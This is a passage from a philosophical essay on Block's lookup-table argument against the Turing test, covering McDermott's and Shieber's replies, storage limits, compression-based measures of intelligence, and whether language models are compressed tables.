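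The intelligence may disappear gradually, with no single step that removes it. A program that looks up its first reply and works out the rest has lost very little, and one that works out only its last reply has lost nearly everything. Ben-Yami discusses this pattern of reasoning, though not McDermott's use of it, in Marshall's interview with him, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*. He observes that no single day ends childhood, but many days together do. If "intelligent" is similarly vague, a long series of harmless-looking rewrites could still end in something unintelligent. The same reply works against McDermott's argument about the actors.

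A more satisfying reply would identify what the rewrites destroy. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that intelligence involves earlier thoughts causing later ones in the right way. If a brain scientist's probe made you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, the announcement would not show that you were clever. In the table, earlier events determine which entry comes next but not what it contains. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another recipe for the sauce. McDermott replies that the table's states differ from those of an ordinary program in detail but not in kind.

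Suppose that, in the game above, the opponent plays 4 and someone tampers with the machine's reply so that the cross goes in 8 instead of 6. The opponent misses the chance to win at 6 and plays 9. The original program's next move depends on the current board, including its own last move, so it now blocks at 6. The table's reply depends only on the opponent's moves, so its entry for "4, then 9" leads it to try to put a second cross in 8.

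No opponent could detect this difference just by playing, and McDermott could fairly point out that people also behave oddly when a surgeon interferes with their brains. But the example does show that unrolling preserves every result a test could measure while removing the connections that made each result depend on the one before. McDermott would need a further argument that intelligence doesn't require those connections. His critics need to explain why it does, and the intuition that looking things up is stupid doesn't explain that.

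### In the making or in the use?

To fill in the six entries, the compiler had to apply the program's rules six times, although a real game would need them at most twice. Similarly, to find out what the Aunt Bertha program would say in every possible conversation, the compiler has to carry out the program's own calculations. McDermott calls the rewrites mindless, but if those calculations amount to thinking when the program runs normally, it is hard to see why they wouldn't when the compiler runs them. In that case, the table is a recording of thinking that was done for every possible conversation before the test began.

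That is very close to what McDermott forbade the actors to do. He could reply that the actors are other people, whereas the program is the contestant itself. A student who works out all the answers the night before and recites them in the exam has still shown her own intelligence. However, the student is still present when she recites her answers, but the compiler has removed everything in the program that computed them.

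So a table may take a great deal of intelligence to make but none to use. The person in Block's example who memorised replies in Chinese would understand them no better if a program had written them.

Two tables could match entry for entry even if actors wrote one and McDermott's compiler wrote the other. They would work in exactly the same way during the test, so if either thinks then, it seems that both do. Yet McDermott disqualifies only the actors' table. His treatment of tables that arise by chance suggests that he doesn't regard origin as decisive. He would deny that most of them have mental states, but he thinks that if one could pass for a person, we couldn't dismiss the possibility that it was equivalent to an unrolled mind. The actors' table could be equivalent to one too, so his ban on actors makes more sense as a rule about who may enter the contest than as a judgement about which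 tables think.

### Ben-Yami's defect

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. He thinks the machine's linguistic behaviour is flawed because it can only reproduce answers that someone gave it in advance. If the programmers had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. He grants that the machine would fool the tester, but only because the tester doesn't know this about its linguistic capacities.

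Ben-Yami's behaviourism is looser than the one Block attacked. He holds that whether someone thinks or wants something must be settled by what is public or could be made public. This includes more than behaviour, and he rejects attempts to define mental states in terms of behaviour. Unknown processes in the brain play no role.

No test of the table would reveal this defect, because the table always has a sensible reply. It would answer stupidly only if it were loaded with different replies, and it would then be a different table.

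The noughts-and-crosses program and a schoolchild also depend on what people put into them, as the table does. The program would play badly if its programmer had given it bad rules, and a child who learns nonsense at school may repeat it. The table differs because it needs a separate answer for every conversation, while the program and the child can apply something general to cases nobody prepared them for. But this difference is in how they produce their answers, so Ben-Yami seems to have described Block's point about processing in behavioural terms.

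Ben-Yami could reply that the filling of the table was not private, since anyone could have watched the programmers do it. That is consistent with his view, but a test score doesn't record what a witness would have seen. If the table had arisen by accident, there would have been no programmers to watch, and an investigator would have to open the machine. Ben-Yami's view therefore gives no more support than Block's to certifying intelligence from answers alone.

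### If McDermott is right

McDermott claims only that we can't rule out that the table is intelligent. He also allows that it may be too big for anyone to imagine it coming into existence, in which case Block's argument fails at its first step. But if he is right that we can't rule out intelligence, an inspector who opens a machine and finds only a table can't yet conclude that the machine is unintelligent. The inspector would still need to know whether the table is equivalent to an intelligent program. Reading the entries would be one way to find out, but they only list what the machine would say, so the inspector would again be judging it by its answers.

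Most thinking involves some looking up, even if McDermott is wrong about a machine that does nothing else. A pupil who multiplies 17 by 23 in the usual way remembers that seven times three is 21 rather than working it out. So finding that a system retrieves stored answers is not enough to judge it unintelligent. An inspector also has to find out how large the stored pieces are and how the system combines them.

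## How large a table of answers would have to be

Physical limits on storage rule out Block's table for all but the shortest conversations. Block based his own rough estimate of the table's size on a 1960 estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's test contains 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

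The tree form of the machine is smaller, because only the judge's remarks create new branches. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the last layer of the tree needs 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Block suggests holding the test in Basic English, a simplified version with 850 words. But even if that left the judge only a million possible sentences, 50 turns would require 10³⁰⁰ replies. Block admits that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

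He mainly replies that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He also considers a critic who treats the link between intelligence and sensible replies as a law of human psychology, not as part of what "intelligence" means. He answers that the table's size conflicts with laws of physics, such as those that limit how finely matter divides and how fast signals travel. Those laws could be different while human psychology stayed the same. The table could then exist alongside people who think as we do, and in that case the supposed law of psychology would be false.

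Block even suggested that the table might be physically possible. He thought the physics of 1981 did not rule out infinitely divisible matter, which could hold the whole table in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that current physics does rule this out. According to the holographic principle, which comes from research on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can contain, however finely its matter divides.

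### A definition that forbids explosion

When Block presented an early version of his paper in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition to exclude the table. On the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks while averting an exponential explosion in the resources needed. These needs grow exponentially if each extra step multiplies them. For example, if one more turn of conversation takes ten times the storage, three more take a thousand times. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had already described averting this kind of explosion as the task of intelligence.

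Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism, since the definition now includes a condition on how the machine produces its answers. That is true, but the concession may be smaller than it sounds. The table's storage is what grows explosively, and an inspector can work out the most a machine could store by measuring the machine, without learning anything about its processing.

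Block also thinks the amendment faces a dilemma, because "averts" could mean either of two things:

- **Postpones the explosion for long enough.** Some version of the table might manage this for a test of reasonable length, and would then count as intelligent.
- **Avoids the explosion altogether.** Human brains may not manage this. Perhaps they also use methods that would explode eventually, and succeed only because the problems people face are short enough.

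Finally, Block describes a machine that seems to satisfy the amended definition on either reading. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. When the judge types a remark, the machine uses Newtonian physics, which Block assumes for convenience, to calculate how the light from the screen would affect those particles, and so what your fingers would type. To simulate you for another hour, it only has to keep solving the same equations, so its work need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. But Block thinks that in a conversation where you would be doing philosophy, the machine would only be computing particle trajectories that mimic your doing it.

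The particle machine is a much weaker counterexample than the table. Block says only that it is "arguably" unintelligent and leaves most of the argument for another occasion. In a footnote, he justifies calling some simulators unintelligent on the grounds that the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. But each state the particle machine calculates depends on the one before, just as each state of your body does. The table lacks those connections, as the tampered game of noughts and crosses showed. Someone could therefore agree with Block about the table and still believe that the particle machine thinks.

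### Why the rate of growth might matter to philosophy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that some differences of quantity are so vast that they have to count as differences in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. On this view, a question about the nature of thought can depend on how fast a machine's storage grows.

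Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call it inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Aaronson admits that there are awkward cases, since a method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one that took *n* to the power 10,000. But he thinks the distinction is a useful middle ground. Finer distinctions, such as that between *n* and 2*n* steps, depend too much on the details of a particular computer. The distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse to capture things we care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one.

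The table illustrates this second fault. Aaronson supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits (each the information in one yes-or-no answer) before one decided that the other was conscious. The number of possible conversations is then finite, so a finite table could handle all of them, and no theorem about what computers can compute in principle could show that a machine must fail the test. A sceptic would have to claim that every program able to pass needs astronomical resources, as the table does. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that claim and sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics.

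Aaronson is more cautious about whether efficiency has anything to do with having a mind. Some critics of Searle have argued that a giant table would not understand its replies, but that a program giving the same replies could be compact only if it had concepts and could reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting and says it appeals to his pride as a complexity theorist, but he is reluctant to endorse it. His reluctance seems sensible, because although a program's small size may be a good sign that it isn't just looking things up, it would be strange if being small were what made it think.

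Rates of growth also don't settle Block's dilemma by themselves, because they describe what happens as a conversation gets longer without limit, and any real test ends. To find out whether a table could delay the explosion in size until the test is over, we have to calculate with actual numbers.

### From a sample of conversations to a capacity

Shieber accepts that Block's table is conceivable, and therefore that passing a test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks passing can come extremely close to guaranteeing it, given a weak assumption about physics. In his version of the amended definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Block had called such amendments ad hoc, but Shieber answers that a ban on exponential storage is simply a precise way to ban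 memorisation.

A tester who can only converse with the system therefore has to establish that it would do well in conversations nobody has tried, and that it does not rely on an enormous store of answers. Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof, a method that computer scientists introduced in 1985. In one example, a prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the verifier can be almost certain that the networks differ, without seeing a conventional proof.

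To apply this to conversation, Shieber imagines a dartboard that is partly red and partly black. If you throw darts at random and three-quarters land on red, much of the board is probably red. The evidence for this would be weak with four darts but strong with a hundred. The board represents all possible conversations, and the red part represents those in which the system would reply sensibly. Shieber supposes that a system has the general capacity if at least half the board is red, and that it passes the test if it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of the conversations tried.

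A Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often a system without the capacity would pass by luck. Suppose the system can handle less than a fraction *a* of all conversations, and a tester tries *k* of them at random. The chance that it does well in more than a fraction *b* of these is below exp(−*ck*), where exp(*x*) means *e*, or about 2.718, to the power *x*, and

*c* = (*b* − *a*)² / (2(1 − *a*)).

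With *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 3/4, *c* is 1/16. Shieber's published figures match the formula in two cases out of three.

| Conversations tried | Limit from the formula | Shieber's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 10²⁷ |

For 300 conversations, the formula gives about 7 in 10⁹, roughly 70 times Shieber's figure. He wrote that if a tester examined as many candidates as there are people on Earth, none would be likely to pass by luck. Under the formula, up to about 60 could be expected to pass. Getting Shieber's error rate from this formula would take 369 conversations. But the formula gives only a loose upper limit. Under a tighter bound, a system that replies sensibly exactly half the time would do well in 225 out of 300 conversations less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so Shieber's conclusion holds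 despite his error.

Choosing conversations at random is harder to define. If the set to choose from included every string of keystrokes, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a machine that always replied "I think your keyboard is stuck" would get almost full marks. The set has to be limited to things a person might plausibly say. Real judges do not choose at random even from those, though Shieber points out that this can help them, because a judge who follows up a suspicious answer may expose a fraud much sooner.

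### The longest test a table could pass

A table that only had to handle the conversations actually tried could be fairly small. To have the general capacity, it must cover at least half of all the possible ones, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Shieber calculates the longest test such a table could pass as follows:

1. English text contains about one bit of information per character, because each letter is fairly predictable from those before it. So there are about 2ⁿ different things a judge might plausibly type in *n* characters.
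2. Even with only one bit for each reply, the table needs about 2ⁿ bits. If it covers only half the possibilities, a table of the same size can last just one character longer.
3. A table with *S* bits of storage can therefore handle at most about log₂ *S* characters. This is the number of times you would have to double one bit to reach *S*.
4. At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, conversation runs at about 16.7 bits a second. The longest test the table can pass, in seconds, is log₂ *S* divided by 16.7.

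For the largest possible *S*, Shieber supposed that the observable universe stored one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale below which, he argued, any attempt to store information would create a black hole. That gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The holographic principle gives only about 10¹²⁰. Even with 10²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover conversations of only roughly 670 characters, or 140 words. In 2006 he published the result that a conversation of less than a minute would expose any machine that relied on memorised replies. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as he assumed, the table would cover only about four minutes of conversation.

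A table the size of the universe would also be useless in practice, because most of its replies would take billions of years to reach the judge. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore required the machine to be small enough for a signal from its farthest part to arrive before the test ended. A smaller machine stores less and can only pass a shorter test, which in turn requires a still smaller machine. The calculation settles at about 27 seconds as the longest test such a machine could pass. This result no longer depends on the age of the universe, the one fact in the earlier argument that might easily have been different.

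| Machine | Storage density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, ignoring signal delays | One bit per 10⁻³⁵-metre cube | 37 seconds |
| Largest machine that can reply in time | Same | 27 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | Same | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius | Same | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius | One terabit per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber summarises the result as a test of "no more than a few seconds", which he says is no Turing test at all. That figure fits the last row better than it fits the physical limit. Strictly, the limit applies only to the judge's words, since only they create new branches in the tree. If the machine talks half the time, the conversation could last about twice as long. Even so, the table would exceed the limit long before Block's hour was over.

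These figures also provide an answer to Block's dilemma. Shieber restates his definition to require that a system can handle remarks whose length in bits is at least log₂ of its storage. The table cannot do this, because covering *n* characters takes more than 2ⁿ bits. People can do it easily. Aaronson puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 10¹⁴, and even if each one stored 100 bits, a person would only need to handle about 53 characters, or 11 words. So it doesn't matter whether the brain's methods would run into a combinatorial explosion in a conversation that lasted a thousand years.

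### A table inside a language model

The same formula applies to a language model, which stores information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. They then used larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits the computer used for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

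At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits. Log₂ of that is about 42, so a model of this size could store a full table for 42 characters of conversation, or some eight words. A judge would nearly reach that limit by typing "What should I cook for my mother tonight?", which has 41 characters. A model a thousand times larger could cover only about ten more characters, or two words.

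Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues worked with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their estimate to a trillion is a large extrapolation. Other estimates of capacity differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. But because the formula takes a logarithm, going from 2 bits to 4 changes the result by only one character. A sensible conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot, on subjects the user chooses, is strong evidence that the chatbot isn't Block's table.

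A language model may still have memorised a great deal. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers trained one model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It could store far less than 1% of that text, but this is enough for many common questions and their answers. When Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn more general patterns instead.

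Ruling out a lookup table does not show that a system is intelligent. A table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, yet a simple calculator with a long enough display could pass a test on randomly chosen pairs using a few rules. Hector Levesque argued in 2009 that even behaviour much simpler than the conversation in Turing's test is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. The calculator suggests that for some tasks those qualities may amount to little more than an efficient procedure. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and allows that a different objection to Turing's test might succeed.

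### Why a fixed set of questions is different

The size argument cannot rule out a stored table of answers when a test has a fixed list of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each with a 1,000-character answer. The answers total 10 million characters, or about 10 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. Even without compression, a language model could store them in about 22 million parameters, which is 0.002% of a trillion-parameter model. Each extra question adds only another kilobyte, whereas in an open conversation each extra character the judge can type doubles the size of the table.

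A fixed battery therefore works only if its questions stay secret and out of the model's training data. Secrecy would not stop Block's imaginary table, but it does help against any table that someone could build, as long as the questions come from a range too wide to store. A written exam can meet that condition if the examiner chooses the questions after the machine is finished, as with the random 20-digit numbers. Conversation meets it almost automatically, because each follow-up question multiplies the number of possible conversations.

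Who asks the questions also matters. In an interactive proof, only the verifier can be sure that the choices were random and secret, so a record of the exchange proves nothing to anyone else. Shieber says the same is true of Turing's test. He compares a published transcript to the "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only what the program can handle. A reader of the transcript cannot tell such a demo from a real test. An outside body that wants to rely on the size argument must therefore choose the questions itself or trust whoever did.

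Even then, a machine with very little storage could pass by forwarding each question to a person and returning the reply. Shieber compares this to a known attack on systems that check identity, in which an impostor relays every challenge to the real owner of the key. To rule out such relaying, a tester has to check what the machine is connected to as well as how much it can store.

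## Compression and learning efficiency as marks of intelligence

Shieber used the size of Block's table to show that nothing like it could pass a real conversation test. Other researchers define intelligence so that a machine must do much with little to qualify. Under such a definition, the table would fail even in a universe with room for it. But these researchers disagree about what a machine should economise on, and one famous formula from this tradition lets the table pass. They therefore also disagree about whether an inspector needs to know the size of a machine's program, its running time or its training history.

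### The size of the program

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed that a machine should pass Turing's test and also hold a compressed representation of the subject matter. They titled a 1998 version of the paper "A non-behavioural, computational extension to the Turing Test". The added requirement is non-behavioural because a transcript doesn't show how compactly a machine stores what it knows. McDermott takes them to require a program of reasonable size.

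*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues) describes the proposal as a response to Searle that relied on two-part messages. The first part states a general rule, and the second lists whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The rules of multiplication, for example, cover every product and leave nothing to list. In most subjects the rule leaves exceptions, and adding to it is worthwhile only if the addition shortens the list by more than its own length.

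The demand for compression has to apply to the form in which a machine actually stores its knowledge, not to the shortest possible form. McDermott's compiler can turn a program that models Aunt Bertha into Block's table, so "run this compiler on this program" is a complete and fairly short description of the table. The table is therefore highly compressible in the mathematical sense, and it fails Dowe and Hajek's test only because the machine stores it in full.

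Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using compression instead of conversation as the test. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The best code gives short descriptions to likely strings and long ones to unlikely strings. A string with probability *p* gets about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and 10 bits for 1/1,024.
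2. To compress text well, a program therefore has to predict it well. It must treat "roses are red" as likelier than "roses are rod", which takes the kind of knowledge people use when they read.
3. A program that knew the probability of every string could work out how likely a person is to give any answer. If a question comes up once in a million exchanges, and the question followed by "Red" comes up six times in ten million, then people answer "Red" 60% of the time.
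4. If the program chose its answers with these probabilities, a judge could not tell it from a person.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a machine can win Turing's game without being an ideal compressor, for example by always giving the most likely answer. Block's table would be a very poor compressor even if its size didn't matter. Its tree form has only one reply for each point in a conversation, so it has no code for anything else Aunt Bertha might have said.

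Mahoney's benchmark is a gigabyte of text from Wikipedia, and a program's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. The restoring program's size counts because a contestant could otherwise store the text in that program and shrink the compressed file to nothing. Mahoney notes that the organisers could have kept the text secret instead, but he wanted anyone to be able to check the results. A tester who worries that a machine has stored its answers has much the same choice between measuring the machine's size and keeping the questions secret.

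### Short programs that are no use

Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, warn against a naive view of intelligence as compression, even though Dowe had helped to start this line of work. One problem is that a program can be short because it leaves out the knowledge needed to pick useful answers from its output. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and 25 symbols to choose from. A few lines of code could print all of its roughly 10^1,834,097 books, which include sensible answers to every question anyone could ask. But to find a particular book you need its catalogue number, which typically contains as much information as the book itself.

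A blind search works out its moves instead of looking them up in a table, so it needs far less memory but far more time. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ games. A computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

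A limit on a program's size therefore needs a limit on its running time too. One measure that combines them, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. But the logarithm makes the penalty for time very small. Even 10¹²⁰ steps add only about 400 bits, the length of a short sentence, so the chess search would still count as simple. Setting a deadline works better, and a tester can do that without inspecting the machine's internals. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that behaviour suited to its circumstances presumably has to be fast enough as well. But a machine could meet a deadline by running many processors at once, so a tester who wants to exclude brute force also has to ask about hardware.

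### A formula that the table can satisfy

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*.

The symbols mean the following:

- ***π*** is the agent. Mathematically, it is only a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far.
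- **Σ** means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. Each environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and its rewards can never total more than 1.
- ***V*** is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment.
- **K** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2⁻ᴷ, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
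- ***Υ***, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests also reward this. The expected number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the sequence and gives 58.

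This formula uses compression only to weight the environments, and places no condition on the agent's size, speed or workings. Legg and Hutter respond to Block's table, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". A table that performed well across a huge range of environments would be intelligent by their definition.

Block's own table would score very low, because it can only converse. Legg and Hutter say the chess computer Deep Blue would also score very low, and they rank it below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. But a table made for the purpose could score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, achieves the maximum score. Since the total reward in any environment is at most 1, nearly all of AIXI's score comes from some finite number of early moves. The agent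 can receive only finitely many different signals at each step, so a finite table could list AIXI's reply to every possible sequence of signals over those moves. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody could work out the whole table, but the table exists in the same sense as Block's.

Legg and Hutter reject definitions that mention limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. They point out that their measure still rewards agents for learning quickly from past data. But the table would also seem to learn, since it contains the moves a fast learner would make.

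The measure also has practical problems. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that approximates it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that the formula ignores an agent's speed and gives more than 99% of the weight to environments with descriptions shorter than eight bits. Only 255 binary strings are that short, so if the objection is right, an agent prepared for a couple of hundred tiny environments could get almost the top score while failing at nearly everything people care about. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed tests that give complex environments more weight and can take time into account.

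### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that developers can make a system skilled without making it intelligent, either by building in the answers, as when an engineer writes a chatbot's reply to each possible query, or by supplying unlimited training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and treat any new situation like the most similar one in its memory. With enough examples, it would play very well. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

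In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula for a system's intelligence is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| *ω* | The value we place on reaching that level |
| Σ, *p* | A sum over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, each multiplied by its probability *p* |
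| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training |
| *P* | Priors: how much of the solution the system contained before training |
| *E* | Experience: how much new and relevant information it received in training |

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty (*GD*), prior knowledge (*P*) and experience (*E*) relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems start with a tenth of the solution (*P* = 0.1) and take the same course of training, on a task with a *GD* of 0.4. The faster learner needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The slower one needs 0.7, so it scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. Block's table starts with all its answers and has nothing left to generalise, so its *GD* and its score are about zero, however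 well it converses.

To apply the formula, an inspector has to know what the developers built in and what the system saw in training. The formula leaves out running time, though Chollet says others could add it. Its exact quantities are impossible to compute because they depend on the shortest possible programs. As a practical substitute, Chollet proposes testing systems on tasks that are new to them and their developers, which is the idea behind his ARC puzzles.

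Chollet's definition also differs from the demand for compression. In one of his examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program stores both points in a small lookup table and copies the label of the nearer one. It labels −0.1 correctly, so it generalises better than the most compressed rule. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can mean keeping information that past data gave no reason to keep.

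Chollet distinguishes the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which he says has no intelligence of its own. When developers train a neural network to play a game, he counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as a skill program. By that reasoning, the intelligence behind a language model would belong to the training procedure, not to the model people talk to. But if the model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in a conversation, it is acquiring a skill itself, and it seems arbitrary not to count it as an intelligent system. An inspector therefore has to decide whether to assess the training procedure or the model before gathering any facts about training.

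### Are language models compressed tables?

Jochen Szangolies argued in 2026 that language models are compressed lookup tables. If so, they might lack intelligence, as the original table does. In 2019, Chollet had similarly likened the neural networks of the time to his program that copies the most similar stored example. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, accepts that Block's table could never fit in the universe, but he thinks language models show that a far smaller unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers.

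A compressed table would have to be vastly smaller than the full one. If a judge types for half of an hour-long conversation, Shieber's formula gives a full table of roughly 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ bits. By the estimate in the previous section, a model with a trillion parameters can hold about 4 × 10¹² bits. Compression could close that gap only if the entries had a great deal in common. A program has to exploit what they share, such as grammar, facts about the world and the habits of speakers, and that is much of what people mean by finding structure. A calculator is a compressed multiplication table in the same sense, because it calculates products instead of storing them.

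In this broad sense, any system is a compressed table if its replies depend only on what someone has said to it. That would include McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha, and a person too if a program could model one. Calling language models compressed tables therefore can't show that they are unintelligent unless it shows the same of all these systems.

The reply also has limits. A language model doesn't reproduce an ideal table. It makes mistakes, and a system that is allowed to get rare cases wrong can leave out the structure they require. Structure also comes in degrees. A simple compressor saves space just by exploiting the fact that "e" is common in English, and nobody would call that understanding. Heavy compression shows that a system has found regularities, but not which ones or whether it uses them to reason. If Szangolies's claim means that models mainly blend stored examples, as Chollet's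 comparison suggests, it is a claim about processing, and researchers have to settle it by testing models on unfamiliar material or looking inside them.

### Does slow learning count against a system?

Language models need far more text than people do. Mahoney estimated that a person takes in about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. He kept his benchmark to that size partly because, with much more text, a program could simply count how often each sentence occurs. The eight-billion-parameter model in the previous section was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters a token, that is about 60,000 gigabytes, or 60,000 lifetimes of language.

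In a commentary in Nature (2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models have general intelligence and that their inefficient learning doesn't count against them. Daily Nous quotes their reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the disparity between children and models is too large for this comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation for it is that babies recognise patterns, while models learn from the sheer quantity of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepts the disparity but asks why it should make the two processes incommensurable.

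Chen and colleagues are right about the two chess masters. Their example stipulates that both play equally well, so how long they trained can't affect how well they play. But that compares their skill, and Chollet would say the faster learner is more intelligent precisely because the skill is equal. *Universal Intelligence* quotes a similar, older definition from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, "capacity to acquire capacity". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, doubts whether intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

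Training times alone don't show which chess master would adapt sooner if the rules changed. We might expect the one-year master to, and that would weaken the example Chen and colleagues use, since general intelligence surely includes coping with such changes. But the slow learner may have spent nine years learning how to learn, and could now be quicker.

Children also have a head start that the comparison of word counts leaves out. Chollet attributes much of human efficiency to innate assumptions about objects, agents, number and space, which evolved over a very long time. He doubts that children inherit much detailed knowledge, because natural selection adds information to DNA very slowly, and only about things that stay stable over long periods. So evolution may explain why children know what to look for, but they still have to learn English after they are born.

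It therefore matters whether "learning efficiency" means how much data a system needed in training or how fast it learns now. A model that needed 60,000 lifetimes of text might still learn a new game in a few minutes, as GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. Only training records can show how much data a model needed, but a tester can measure how fast it learns now by giving it a new task.

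## Behaviour as evidence of intelligence and not its definition

Someone can accept Block's argument in full and still treat a machine's answers as evidence of intelligence. The philosopher James Moor defended Turing's test as a source of inductive evidence, not as a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his view that passing a rigorous version would give us "sufficient good evidence" to infer that a machine was intelligent. It also quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing again declined to define thinking and said that, if he had to, he could probably call it only "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

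### Judging machines as we judge people

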